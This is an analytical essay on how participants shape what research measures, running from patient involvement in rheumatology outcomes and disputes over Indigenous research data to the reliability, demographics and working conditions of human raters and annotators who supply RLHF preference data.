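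A case history like this can show that researchers missed a concept or lost the use of their data, but not how often either happens, since people tend to write about scandals and successes. It also rarely shows what would have happened if patients had not been involved.

### Fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis

OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) is an international network of clinicians, researchers, regulators and drug companies. It began in 1992, after two of its founders noticed that European and North American arthritis trials used different outcomes, which made their results hard to combine (Tugwell, Boers and colleagues, *OMERACT*, 2007). Participants at the first conference agreed on a core set of seven outcomes for every trial: pain, tender joints, swollen joints, physical function, a blood test for inflammation, and overall ratings by the patient and the clinician.

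OMERACT endorses a measure only if it measures what it is supposed to, distinguishes between the states that matter (such as before and after treatment), and is practical to use. These three tests help researchers choose between measures of pain, but they can't reveal that an outcome is missing from the list. *Patient Perspective* (Kirwan and Hewlett, 2007) reports that participants in the meetings that produced the core set considered many possible outcomes but never mentioned fatigue.

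Delegates at OMERACT's 1996 rheumatology conference named fatigue as a major concern and listed eight ways to measure it, but nothing came of this for six years. In 2000, delegates were discussing how large an improvement must be to matter when they realised that patients might not agree with doctors. They voted to invite patients to the next conference.

Eleven patients attended the conference in 2002. When someone brought up fatigue, a delegate said that everybody gets tired, and a patient stood up to say that this was nothing like ordinary tiredness. One physician later admitted they had never heard of fatigue as a problem in rheumatology. After the conference, the physician asked patients about it, and nearly all said they had it.

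An Irish study shows how a fixed list of symptoms can miss a patient priority. Researchers asked 58 women with rheumatoid arthritis to rate the importance of their symptoms, and pain came first. Fatigue was not on the list. Four years later, after the 2002 conference, the researchers added fatigue, and it replaced pain as the women's priority for improvement. The women's illness may have changed in that time, so the new list may not explain the whole difference. But the first survey could not have shown that fatigue mattered most.

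Researchers also sent a questionnaire to 323 British patients, and fatigue and well-being ranked just below pain and independence, and above joint symptoms. Bacci, DeLozier and colleagues (2017), in *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness*, cite estimates that between 42 and 90 percent of patients have fatigue. The wide range suggests that studies defined fatigue differently, but even the lowest estimate makes it a common symptom.

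*Patient Perspective* (Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers checked, before the 2006 conference, whether fatigue scores merely duplicated the existing measures. Using data from three studies, they predicted each measure from all the others and calculated its unexplained variation as a share of the total unexplained variation in that study. Fatigue's share was 22 percent in one small study, 27 percent in another, and 13 percent in the largest, which had 1,043 patients. Equal shares would have been about 14 percent in the small studies and 12.5 percent in the largest, so fatigue contributed at least as much as the average core measure.

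This test can't distinguish information from noise. If patients had chosen their fatigue scores at random, no other measure would have predicted them, and fatigue would have had the largest share. The actual scores were not that random. When 15 patients whose treatment had not changed completed one fatigue scale twice, a week apart, the correlation between their scores was 0.85. For 12 patients who completed a simpler scale twice, it was 0.65.

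At the end of the 2006 conference, 89 percent of voters agreed that studies of rheumatoid arthritis should measure fatigue "whenever possible", in addition to the core set. Many later accounts simply say that fatigue joined the core set.

Trials were slow to start reporting fatigue. *The reporting of patient-reported outcomes in studies of patients with rheumatoid arthritis* (2016) found that 14.4 percent of 250 recent articles reported fatigue, while 68 percent reported physical function. Fewer than half of the articles described randomised trials, for which OMERACT designed the core set, so the fatigue figure for trials alone may be higher. Kirwan and de Wit had written in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT* (2011) that trials already widely measured fatigue.

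Missing fatigue scores can affect conclusions about treatment. In *Exploring the effect on primary endpoints in trials testing targeted therapy interventions*, Lage-Hansen, Svendsen and colleagues examined 115 drug trials and found that only 17 reported all eight core outcomes, including fatigue. Across all the trials, physical disability was the outcome most closely associated with success on the standard test of response to treatment, which does not itself include fatigue. In the 17 complete trials, fatigue was most closely associated with success. Lage-Hansen and colleagues warn that the evidence is limited and that missing data strongly influenced their results.

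The agreement to measure fatigue also didn't settle how to ask about it. Kirwan and Hewlett report that patients in focus groups distinguished an overwhelming fatigue from normal tiredness. But in interviews that Bacci and colleagues cite, 71 percent of patients used the word "tiredness" to describe their symptoms and 46 percent used "fatigue". Bacci and colleagues, several of whom worked for the drug company Eli Lilly, tested a single daily question about the patient's worst tiredness. More patients may recognise that word, but some may also use it to report ordinary tiredness after a late night.

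### What the patients needed, and how much power they had

OMERACT (2018) defines equal participation as the opportunity to take part fully in the research process, see all of a working group's materials and vote on its decisions. Equal votes did not give the patients control. *Successful Stepwise Development of Patient Research Partnership* (de Wit, Kirwan and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients made up about 7 percent of those attending in 2006, so the 89 percent majority was mostly professionals. Patients gained influence by raising a subject and persuading others to take it seriously.

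Patients took part in 7.5 hours of the OMERACT programme in 2002 and 47 hours in 2016, and they needed a lot of support to do this. OMERACT funded their attendance, gave them introductory sessions, and from 2008 paired newcomers with experienced patients. Patients arrived a day early and had time to rest during the conference. They also produced a glossary of technical terms, which OMERACT now gives to everyone.

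The selection process still favours certain patients. A physician usually proposes them, and they must speak English, travel abroad and manage an intense four-day conference. Someone too exhausted to travel can't attend, although she may know more about severe fatigue than those who can. De Wit and colleagues also worry that patients who return many times may start to think like professionals. Some researchers said they hesitated to criticise patients' contributions, which is also a risk.

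A later project on psoriatic arthritis, a related disease, gave patients a larger role. *Classification and Outcome Measures for Psoriatic Arthritis* (Leung, Ogdie and colleagues, 2018) describes focus groups with 130 patients in seven countries, followed by a meeting where 12 patients and 12 clinicians discussed which outcomes to select. They recommended measuring fatigue, among other outcomes, in every trial.

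All the 2010 conference participants interviewed about patients' influence said that fatigue would not have been on the agenda without the patients. Some of the evaluators had helped bring patients into OMERACT, but the six years of inaction after 1996 support the claim. However, researchers elsewhere were already publishing on fatigue in the 1990s, so OMERACT might have taken it up eventually. The patients probably made the change happen sooner, though nobody can say by how many years.

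### How often patients choose what a questionnaire measures

Wiering, de Boer and Delnoij (2016), in *Patient involvement in the development of patient‐reported outcome measures*, reviewed how researchers had developed 193 questionnaires on which patients report their own health. Patients had no involvement in developing 25.9 percent of the questionnaires. They helped to develop the questions for 58.5 percent, to check that people understood the questions for 50.8 percent, and to decide what to measure for only 10.9 percent.

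Even that last figure depends on a generous definition. For most of these questionnaires, researchers had already chosen the outcome, such as quality of life, and patients helped divide it into parts. Patients' suggestions were unrestricted in only two of the 193 cases. Wiering and colleagues expected more involvement in newer questionnaires but found no consistent increase. They relied on published descriptions, so they may have missed involvement that researchers didn't report.

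Shakhnenko, Hovsepyan and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating patients' input in the development and validation of patient-reported outcome measures*, report much higher figures for cancer questionnaires, with patients involved in every phase in 35 percent of studies. But they included only studies that had involved patients, so this doesn't mean that practice has improved. In one example, as with fatigue, patients suggested problems that clinicians had not identified. They added dry mouth, an altered sense of smell and self-consciousness while eating to the problems considered for a questionnaire about swallowing after removal of the voice box.

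### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live in and around the Grand Canyon. Many have diabetes, and around 1990 the tribe agreed to let researchers from Arizona State University take blood to look for a genetic cause. About 100 members signed a consent form that described the project more broadly, as a study of the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders".

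Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 at a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The migration research was especially unwelcome because it implied that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, while Havasupai tradition places their origin in the canyon.

The tribe and some of its members sued in 2004. In 2010, the university agreed to pay 41 members a total of $700,000, return the remaining samples and apologise. Therese Markow, the geneticist who had led the project, maintained that she had acted ethically and had consent for wider research. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether she was right. Judged only by the form's wording, her case was stronger for research on schizophrenia, which is a disorder, than for research on migration.

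The dispute shows that researchers can lose valid data if the people who supplied it did not understand or accept how it would be used. It doesn't show that any of the genetic findings were wrong. After 2010, anyone who wanted to repeat or extend the diabetes research could use those samples only if the tribe agreed.

Nanibaa' Garrison interviewed geneticists and the chairs of university ethics boards about the Havasupai case. She reported in 2013 that it had made them more aware of Indigenous concerns but had little direct effect on their own work. The US government revised its rules on research with human subjects in 2017. Consent forms for studies that collect identifiable samples must now say whether researchers might remove the names and use the samples in other studies without asking again. The Havasupai case was one of several disputes over stored samples in those years, so this change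 can't be attributed to it alone.

The revised rules would only partly protect a tribe. Researchers can still reuse samples without new consent if nobody can readily identify the donors. But even if a paper about inbreeding among the Havasupai names no one, it affects every member of the tribe, including those who never gave blood.

### Tribal review and ownership of data

Some tribes review research through their own boards. University ethics boards mainly consider risks to the individuals in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. A tribal board can consider harm to the whole tribe. The Navajo Nation's board also reviews papers before publication and treats the data as belonging to the Nation. In Canada, First Nations have adopted the principles of ownership, control, access and possession, under which a community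 decides who may use data about it and can itself hold the data.

In the national partnership surveys, tribal approval had no clear link with engagement, but a tribe that controlled its samples could have stopped the migration research before it began. If that control keeps outsiders from seeing the data, however, they can't check the analysis. A board that can block publication might also suppress an accurate but embarrassing result. A tribe and its researchers can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the board may comment, correct errors and publish a reply, but may not change the findings.

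### The Barrow alcohol study

Much of the case for reviewing results before publication comes from a study in Barrow, now called Utqiagvik, a mostly Inupiat town on Alaska's Arctic coast. In 1979, local officials who were worried about drinking commissioned research from a team in Philadelphia that included the psychiatrist Edward Foulks. The team interviewed 88 people about their drinking and gave them the Michigan Alcoholism Screening Test, a standard questionnaire.

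In January 1980, the researchers publicised their findings in the national press before the town had properly discussed them. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Alcohol Plagues Eskimos", and other reports described an alcoholic society that might not survive. Many residents felt humiliated. According to later accounts, the publicity also hurt the local government's credit rating.

Critics objected to the measurement as well as the publicity. Nobody had validated the Michigan test among the Inupiat. Its author had developed it with groups such as hospital patients and convicted drunk drivers in Michigan. Respondents report whether they have ever had certain experiences, each worth a number of points, and anyone who scores five or more is classed as an alcoholic. Attending a single meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous is worth five points, so a woman who went to one meeting in her twenties and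 has not had a drink since would count as an alcoholic.

Other questions may measure something besides drinking. An arrest for drunken behaviour is worth two points, but the number of arrests in a town depends on its police as well as its drinkers. Respondents also say whether they consider themselves normal drinkers. A moderate drinker might say no in a community where many people disapprove of all alcohol, and a heavy drinker might say yes where heavy drinking is common. This failure of measurement invariance was a bigger problem than the small sample, which gave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a figure near 50 percent.

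This does not prove that the researchers overestimated the harm from alcohol. Local officials had commissioned the study because they could see serious problems, and the test may have missed some people while wrongly including others. But those officials did not speak for everyone in Barrow, and most residents had no say in how the researchers defined alcoholism or announced the results. Foulks himself later published a critical account, "Misalliances in the Barrow Alcohol Study".

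### The People Awakening project

In the 1990s, Alaska Native leaders and researchers at the University of Alaska Fairbanks began a project on how people stayed sober. The leaders wanted to study this because so much research had already described drinking. A coordinating council with an Alaska Native majority helped choose the questions and methods and interpret the results.

The People Awakening project recorded the life histories of 101 Alaska Natives, including people who had recovered from drinking problems, people who had never drunk, and people who drank without problems. The last two groups would score low on the Michigan test, which does not measure how they avoided trouble. In the interviews, sobriety meant more than abstinence and included thinking about the consequences of one's actions and meeting one's responsibilities to family and community.

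The team then turned these ideas into measures, including a scale of how strongly young people felt that their welfare was tied to their family, their community and the natural environment. The researchers tested 18 questions with 284 Alaska Native young people and kept the 12 that worked best. Scores were positively correlated with measures of other qualities that the team expected to protect against alcohol abuse and suicide, such as having reasons to live. This supports the scale's validity, although the comparison measures were also self-reports, and the correlation doesn't show that high scorers will drink less.

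The interviews are similarly limited. Everyone interviewed was sober or drank without problems, so the interviews can't show which experiences set these people apart from problem drinkers. Even if 80 of the 101 had credited a supportive grandparent, for example, 80 percent of problem drinkers might have had one too.

People Awakening did not estimate how many people had a drinking problem, so it is not a corrected version of the Barrow study. A town planning a treatment centre would still need that number. The two projects differed in funding, period and aims, as well as in who controlled them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of participation. To do that, researchers would have to develop one scale with community partners and another without them, give both to the same young people, and see which better predicted who later developed a drinking problem.

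## Experiments and reanalyses on AI raters

The alcohol questionnaire in Barrow asked about people's own lives, so most of them had a true answer to give. A rater who has to score a chatbot's greeting out of 100 may have no opinion about it, but the form records a number anyway. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out how often this happens before they decide how to combine ratings. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on people's ratings.)

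### What a rating may contain

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave such different answers that they probably had no opinion to report. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues add three other kinds of response and suggest checks for telling them apart:

| Response | What the rating reflects | Check |
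|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | Give the rater the same item again later |
| Constructed preference | A judgement the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
| Measurement artifact | A misread item, or a habit such as picking the first answer | Swap the order of the answers; look for high scores on obvious failures |
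| Genuine preference | A view the rater already held | The rating survives the other checks and fits the rater's scores on related items |

Constructed preferences can still be useful. If a rater picks answer A in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. Constructed preferences become a problem if the wording or the order of the answers drives the choice, because the model will learn to exploit those features.

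Consistency checks can't detect a failure of measurement invariance. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass every check, though they are measuring different things. To discover this, a developer has to interview raters or test statistically whether items work differently in different groups.

### How often raters contradict themselves

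Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar items that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

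The PRISM figure overstates the problem. In about half of the 136 cases, the two answers were not identical, so the rater may have liked one better. The researchers also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs, but this figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, each of which opened with up to four answers to the same prompt, and comparing those answers would produce up to about 48,000 pairs. If most of the pool comes from these comparisons, the 56 percent largely reflects raters scoring different answers differently, as they were supposed to.

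The better evidence is 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Their criteria included whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it's not surprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. PRISM also wasn't designed to test whether people score the same answer consistently. After the opening turn it showed people two answers from the same model, so some of these raters may have seen two identical answers at once and felt they had to score them differently.

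PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, which allows a test of how wording affects ratings. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time. Gaps this large occurred for 5 percent of raters on two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but for 24 percent on two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0.

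A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have had reasons to disagree. On average, they scored the reactor prompt that mentioned "ignoring alarms" 15 points higher than the one about suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows nothing about reactors may not realise that the two are equally dangerous. In that case the remedy is to ask someone who knows about reactors, because rewording the question or paying more for the answer would not help much.

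### Does removing inconsistent raters remove a point of view?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the combined judgement stricter.

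The main reported result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but the appendix supports a lower figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen labels is 11.3 percent, and the 18.6 percent figure appears to be the sum of the two results. Because PluriHarms includes many borderline prompts by design, removing half of the raters at random would also have flipped some labels, but the researchers do not report how many.

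This ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about children and 40 to every prompt about privacy. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. A second rater reads each prompt closely and gives 10, 50 or 90 depending on how dangerous the request is, whatever the theme. His ratio is about 1, so he looks inconsistent. The PluriHarms prompts were written at every level of harm from the same starting points, so a careful rater should give a wide range of scores within a theme.

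Even a perfect measure of consistency could remove a minority view. Suppose 30 of 50 consistent raters and 18 of 50 inconsistent raters call a prompt harmful. The full panel votes 52 to 48 that it is harmless, but after filtering, 60 percent of the remaining raters call it harmful. Filtering would mostly exclude permissive raters. They would probably not come from any one demographic group, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

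Repeating some items is a fairer test because it compares each rater only with herself. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, at least 20 items apart. If five raters each score 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A developer can use the results to find bad items as well as careless raters. For example, if half the raters change their score when a greeting is repeated, it makes sense to stop asking about greetings.

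Other filters carry a similar risk. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, want to learn from ordinary chatbot users, who are unpaid and sometimes click at random. They show each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ (from 0 to 1) picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

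With $\mu = 0.7$, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70 percent of the time and a random clicker picks it 50 percent of the time. But a careful user who likes short answers might also pick the stronger model only half the time if the weaker one writes more briefly. The filter would then discard her choices along with the random clicks. When users ask about different things, Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users before filtering, which might help if users in a group also share tastes.

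### Who rates what in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to keep such differences visible. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They matched their British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to stop countries with many Prolific workers from dominating. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. The researchers paid £9 an hour regardless of what people answered, which came to about £10.50 for the average participant.

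Participants first described their values and what they wanted from a model. They then chose their own topics for six conversations, two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. For each opening prompt, they scored up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers didn't define a good answer, because they wanted to record people's own standards. This design gives raters more say than a fixed pair of answers does, although the researchers still chose the models and limited answers to about 50 words.

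People's stated preferences correlated only weakly with how they judged answers in conversation. Some people may not have known their preferences until they saw an answer, and others may have discussed topics where a stated preference, such as one for creativity, did not matter. So a developer can't assume that a survey of values will predict which answers people choose.

Different groups raised somewhat different topics. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between groups and topics, and 11 percent were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. But most topics attracted a mixture of people. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious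 participants asked whether God exists.

Model rankings also changed with the raters. In a list of 21 models, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, and the participants' choice of topics also affected the results. Zephyr-7b, for example, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones. A developer who sees a model fall in the rankings after recruiting in a new country can't tell from the ranking alone whether people there have different tastes or asked about different things.

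Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose instead of a representative group of 100 Americans, the outcome was slightly better on average for the American sample as a whole but worse for non-white people. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 percent chance of giving the answer a participant liked best among those shown.

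PRISM participants had a real say in what they talked about, but not in what happened to the data. Kirk and colleagues call this participation "thin", partly because people who supply feedback don't usually share the profits from it.

### How well identity predicts a rating

The newer studies suggest that, even if groups differ, recruiting one rater from each and treating her as the group's representative would work badly.

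In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of prompt features and rater traits on harm ratings. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm, explained 27.3 percent of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the model included interactions between traits. Raters who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, and those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

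Even the small effects of traits are uncertain. The statistical model accounted for some prompts being more harmful than others, but not for some raters being stricter overall. It therefore treated 150 ratings from one strict rater as 150 separate pieces of evidence about everyone with her traits. The 6.9 percent figure also depends on 24 predictors and only 100 raters. With so few raters, 24 meaningless traits would explain about a quarter of the differences between raters' average scores by chance.

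In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed datasets of harmful language, allowing for some raters being stricter than others. One dataset had about 13,000 judgements by 262 people of how offensive Reddit comments were, and another had about 17,700 judgements of hate speech by 1,385 people. No demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect of its own in either dataset. An earlier analysis of the Reddit data had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think their result may differ because they allowed for individual strictness. Their method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it can miss weak ones.

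Some combinations of person and text did matter. Hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. An average over all comments would hide this, because the age groups differ only on comments that contain such words. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) similarly notes that effects seem strongest when the text concerns the rater's own identity, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. This is a better argument for recruiting raters based on the subject they will judge than a general belief that demographic groups rate differently.

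Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found equally small demographic effects in three datasets. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the disagreement about an item. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 percent, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

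They also tested whether language models could predict a person's rating better when given the person's demographics. This made little difference for individuals, and the accuracy of models trained to reason about demographics fell slightly, from 58.3 to 56.5 percent. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had rated an item, the squared error fell from 0.120 to 0.075. Averaging cancels out individual quirks and leaves the small differences that people in a group share.

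Those small differences can still decide a label. Suppose 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another call a comment offensive. In a pool with equal numbers from each, group membership explains 1 percent of the variation, and two members of the same group agree only one percentage point more often than two people from different groups. Knowing someone's group is therefore almost no help in predicting their answer. Yet by majority vote, a large panel from the first group would label the comment inoffensive, and one from the second would label it offensive. A developer therefore has good reason to recruit a varied panel without treating any member as a spokesperson for their group.

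### Asking raters to consider their own position

Demographic forms also can't show which part of a person's background mattered for a particular label. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked the raters themselves, in an exercise they call reflexive annotating. Thirty Prolific workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they marked the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the relevant parts of their identity, and explained why.

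The explanations included information that a score would have left out. One woman tagged her gender when she discussed the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she discussed the beauty product. Another had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but then noticed that requiring native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual applicants. She may have made a better judgement the second time, or she may have looked for unfairness because the exercise had just asked her to think about discrimination. The researchers had also written cues about discrimination into the texts.

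This was a qualitative study with no comparison group, so it can't show that reflection makes labels more accurate or more stable. Some of the five people who gave follow-up interviews described guilt or painful memories. Other workers wrote very little, which the researchers interpret as a way of protecting themselves from the task, though they might just have been in a hurry. The tags weren't always reliable. One woman wrote mainly about people who couldn't afford the product, but tagged her comment "gender".

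Reflection is also expensive. The average worker spent 32 minutes on two texts, which at £9 an hour comes to £2.40 a text. That might be worthwhile for writing a rubric or settling a dispute, but hardly for a hundred thousand comparisons. To find out whether reflection improves labels, researchers could randomly assign raters either to reflect on a text or to reread it for the same amount of time, then have everyone rate it again a week later.

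### A hypothesis about tired and distressed raters

A rater's judgement may also change during the job. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and averaging their ratings would not remove the shift.

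They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose 20 percent of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the comforting answer now wins 53 percent of the time, and a reward model would score it 0.12 points higher. Training can enlarge this small lead. In the standard formula, the odds of the model giving the comforting answer grow by a factor of

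$$e^{0.12/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is about 3.3, so two answers that were equally likely become 77 and 23 percent likely.

None of this is an empirical result about raters. The evidence that such work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say direct evidence from preference rating is limited. They propose an audit that would measure features such as how early a model offers comfort, and a pilot on three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model. The pilot would test whether researchers can measure these features reliably, whether the features occur together as predicted, and whether they vary with the type of prompt and the stage of training. It would not test whether strain on raters caused them. If a model is unusually comforting,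 that might be because its developer wanted it to be. A convincing test would randomly assign raters to see distressing or neutral material, then have them all compare the same answers. Such an experiment would need careful ethical review.

### Forms, pay and help from AI

The design of a rating form can lead to bad labels even when the rater is calm and attentive. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rechecked part of Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of preference data. Some labels were plain mistakes. For example, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original rater preferred an answer that offered more board games. In other cases both answers were harmful or wrong, but the form had no option for "both are bad", so the rater had to pick one. When the people rechecking the labels disagreed, the main reasons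 were that they applied different criteria (29 percent) or differed in how strict they were (37 percent).

Clearer instructions might reduce disagreement about criteria, and a "both are bad" option would let raters reject both responses, which a forced choice prevents. But Yeh and colleagues only rechecked old labels and did not test whether either change produces better data. Less disagreement is also not always an improvement, since raters can agree and still be wrong.

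In the classic experiment on pay, *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered crowdworkers different amounts for sorting pictures and solving word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more work but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they did not feel more generously paid. As in the vaccine survey, the size of the payment made little difference to the quality of the answers. But the experiment did not tie pay to agreement with other raters, and results from sorting pictures are a poor guide to how people judge medical advice.

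Workers can now also use language models to do more tasks in less time. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of crowdworkers used one when asked to summarise medical abstracts. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, put the share at about 30 percent when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Raters who only choose between two answers have less to gain from a model, because choosing takes less time than writing a summary. But models have improved a great deal since 2023, and raters who must also write a reason for every choice have more to gain.

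The usual quality checks would not catch raters who ask a chatbot for their answers, and might even favor them. Suppose 70 of 100 raters judge two answers themselves and prefer A by 40 to 30, while the other 30 ask the same chatbot, which picks B. B then wins by 60 to 40. The 30 who used the chatbot agree with each other perfectly and would probably give similar answers if the developer repeated the item. A filter for consistency would therefore keep them and remove some of the raters who judged for themselves.

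## Field studies of annotators and red-teamers at work

At a labelling company, a reviewer may change an annotator's answer before it enters the data, and the client can overrule them both, whereas in most rating experiments the answer goes straight in. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how this works at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They observed the work for several weeks in 2019 and drew on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, some of them at other firms. Both companies recruited people with few other options. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly from poor neighbourhoods, and the one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East.

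### Who decides what a label means

One of the Sofia company's clients was building a facial recognition model for mobile phones. The client emailed instructions for annotators to draw a box around every face in a set of snapshots and record each person's sex, age group and ethnicity. Annotators could choose from seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no entry for Arabs or Kurds, although most of the company's annotators came from the Middle East.

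The annotator who ran the project said everything was clear and nobody had asked him a question. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a snapshot whether a woman was over 65, the annotator zoomed in on the skin around her eyes. Agreement among the annotators might mean only that they had all followed the instructions in the email. The company also knew too little about where the pictures came from to check the age or ethnicity labels.

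In Buenos Aires, a question about a label went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. One reviewer recalled being certain that she had labelled something correctly until the client rejected it, and then deciding that she had been wrong. She may have been wrong, but clients can also make mistakes or write unclear instructions. Neither of the two companies studied kept a record of who had settled a disputed label or why, and staff at both defined quality as doing what the client expects.

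Annotators didn't necessarily want more freedom. One prospective client asked the Buenos Aires team to count vehicles in video from a petrol station, using categories the team invented. The team argued about whether an SUV is a car, and the quality analyst tried to guess what the client would value. To save time, each annotator counted only one type of vehicle. The analyst worried about how to check the counts, but said the client would not pay for a second person to repeat them. A miscount by one person would probably have stayed in the data, so this is the study's most direct link between cost and data quality.

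### Instructions backed by threats

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended this research to three online platforms in Venezuela, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews. The two studies are not independent, because some of the interviews come from the earlier study, and both include the same quotation from the founder of the Sofia company.

Platform workers had no team leader to consult and could not send feedback to the client. One worker, Gonzalo, described a task on hateful social media posts in which the client marked his work wrong if he labelled a post hateful and the client disagreed. His example was "kick the latinos out", which he thought a Latino would interpret differently from the client. Other instructions on the same platform defined hate speech as hostility towards a group based on a protected attribute, which seems to cover his example.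 If so, the client was departing from the platform's usual definition, and Gonzalo could not point this out.

Some instructions warned that people who gave low-quality answers would be "banned and not paid". Workers earned about $20 a week on average, when Venezuela's minimum wage was reportedly around $1 a month. One woman with diabetes had to pay for her own insulin, and the platform was her only income. Suppose a worker with average earnings expects the client to want a different label from the one she believes in. If choosing her own label carries a 1 percent risk of a ban, and a ban would cost her four weeks' income, the expected cost is 80 cents, while the item may pay only a few cents. That gives her a much stronger reason to conform than a 5-cent bonus for matching the majority would.

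The platforms also held back earnings until a worker had accumulated between $5 and $12. Anyone they banned before that point lost the money.

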